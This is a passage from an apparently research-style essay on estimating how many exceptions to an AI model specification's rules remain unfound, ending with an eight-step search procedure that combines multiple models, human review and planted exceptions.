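As the correlation rises, the searches find fewer different exceptions and appear more complete.

This can happen even if neither model copies the other. Suppose 50 of the exceptions are obvious and the other 50 never occur to either model. One model finds 80% of the obvious ones and the other finds 60%, independently. Their lists again contain 40 and 30 exceptions, with an expected overlap of 0.8 × 0.6 × 50 = 24. The estimate of 50 is then correct for the obvious exceptions but leaves out all the others.

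Invalid suggestions can raise the estimate. If each list also contains ten bad suggestions that the other lacks, the estimated total is 50 × 40 / 12, or about 167. The estimate also depends on whether the reviewer counts the calendar and the photo album as one exception or two. If someone deliberately assigns the two searches to different parts of the problem, the overlap will be low even if few exceptions remain to be found.

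If people have removed the bad suggestions and the searches were not directed toward different cases, a small overlap between two models' lists is good evidence that many exceptions remain, but a large overlap is poor evidence that few do. Comparing a model's list with one that people wrote without its help should give a better estimate of how many remain, though people also tend to think of the obvious cases first.

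### A search procedure

The following procedure combines these findings. Researchers have tested several of its steps separately, mostly on other material, but have not tested the whole procedure.

1. Write down the rule and the reason for it. For reversible actions, the reason is that the user can recover from mistakes. This tells the searcher which facts would remove the reason, such as someone else being able to undo the action. The step is untested as a way to find exceptions.

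2. Divide the search into narrow questions. One might ask who else is affected, another what happens if the usual conditions are reversed, and another which duties compete with the rule. Dang and colleagues showed that narrow questions help with network standards, and prompts to think in opposites helped reasoning models with number games. Neither has had a test on a model specification.

3. Ask several models and several people, separately, for many exceptions at once. Start each model afresh, without its earlier findings. The value of fresh starts has some support from network standards, and the value of asking for a list comes from tests on jokes and factual questions. How much people add is unmeasured.

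4. Pool the suggestions without voting, merge those that would need the same change to the rule, and have people remove the invalid ones. A model can help to sort them, but people should also check a sample of what it rejects, in case it has thrown out good exceptions.

5. Give each case to several models in new conversations, as an ordinary request that doesn't mention the suspected exception. Read the cases that divide them first. Zhang and colleagues tested this use of disagreement on the Model Spec.

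6. Have people read a random sample of the cases on which the models agree and follow the text. If the rule gave the wrong verdict in 1% of such cases, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. This is the only step aimed directly at shared blind spots among the models that follow the rule, and it is untested. It also can't reveal a case that nobody wrote.

7. Hide some known exceptions and see whether the search finds them. The authors could remove a clause from the rule, or keep back cases that users have reported. Software testers do something similar when they plant faults in a program. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), clarifying a specification made coding agents' tests more valid, but the tests still caught few of the planted faults. So valid test cases are no guarantee of a thorough search. For norms this step is untested, and a model may remember a published exception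 from its training.

8. Change the rule and search again, because a new clause brings new cases under it. An exact description of each failure may help a model with the rewriting. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model repaired a formal specification in one round after seeing every case that it had got wrong, while a smaller Haiku model stayed at 6 out of 28 through three rounds. A program could check those repairs. If OpenAI added "unless someone else can undo the action" to its rule, people would have to check whether the assistant had started permanently deleting files from every shared folder.
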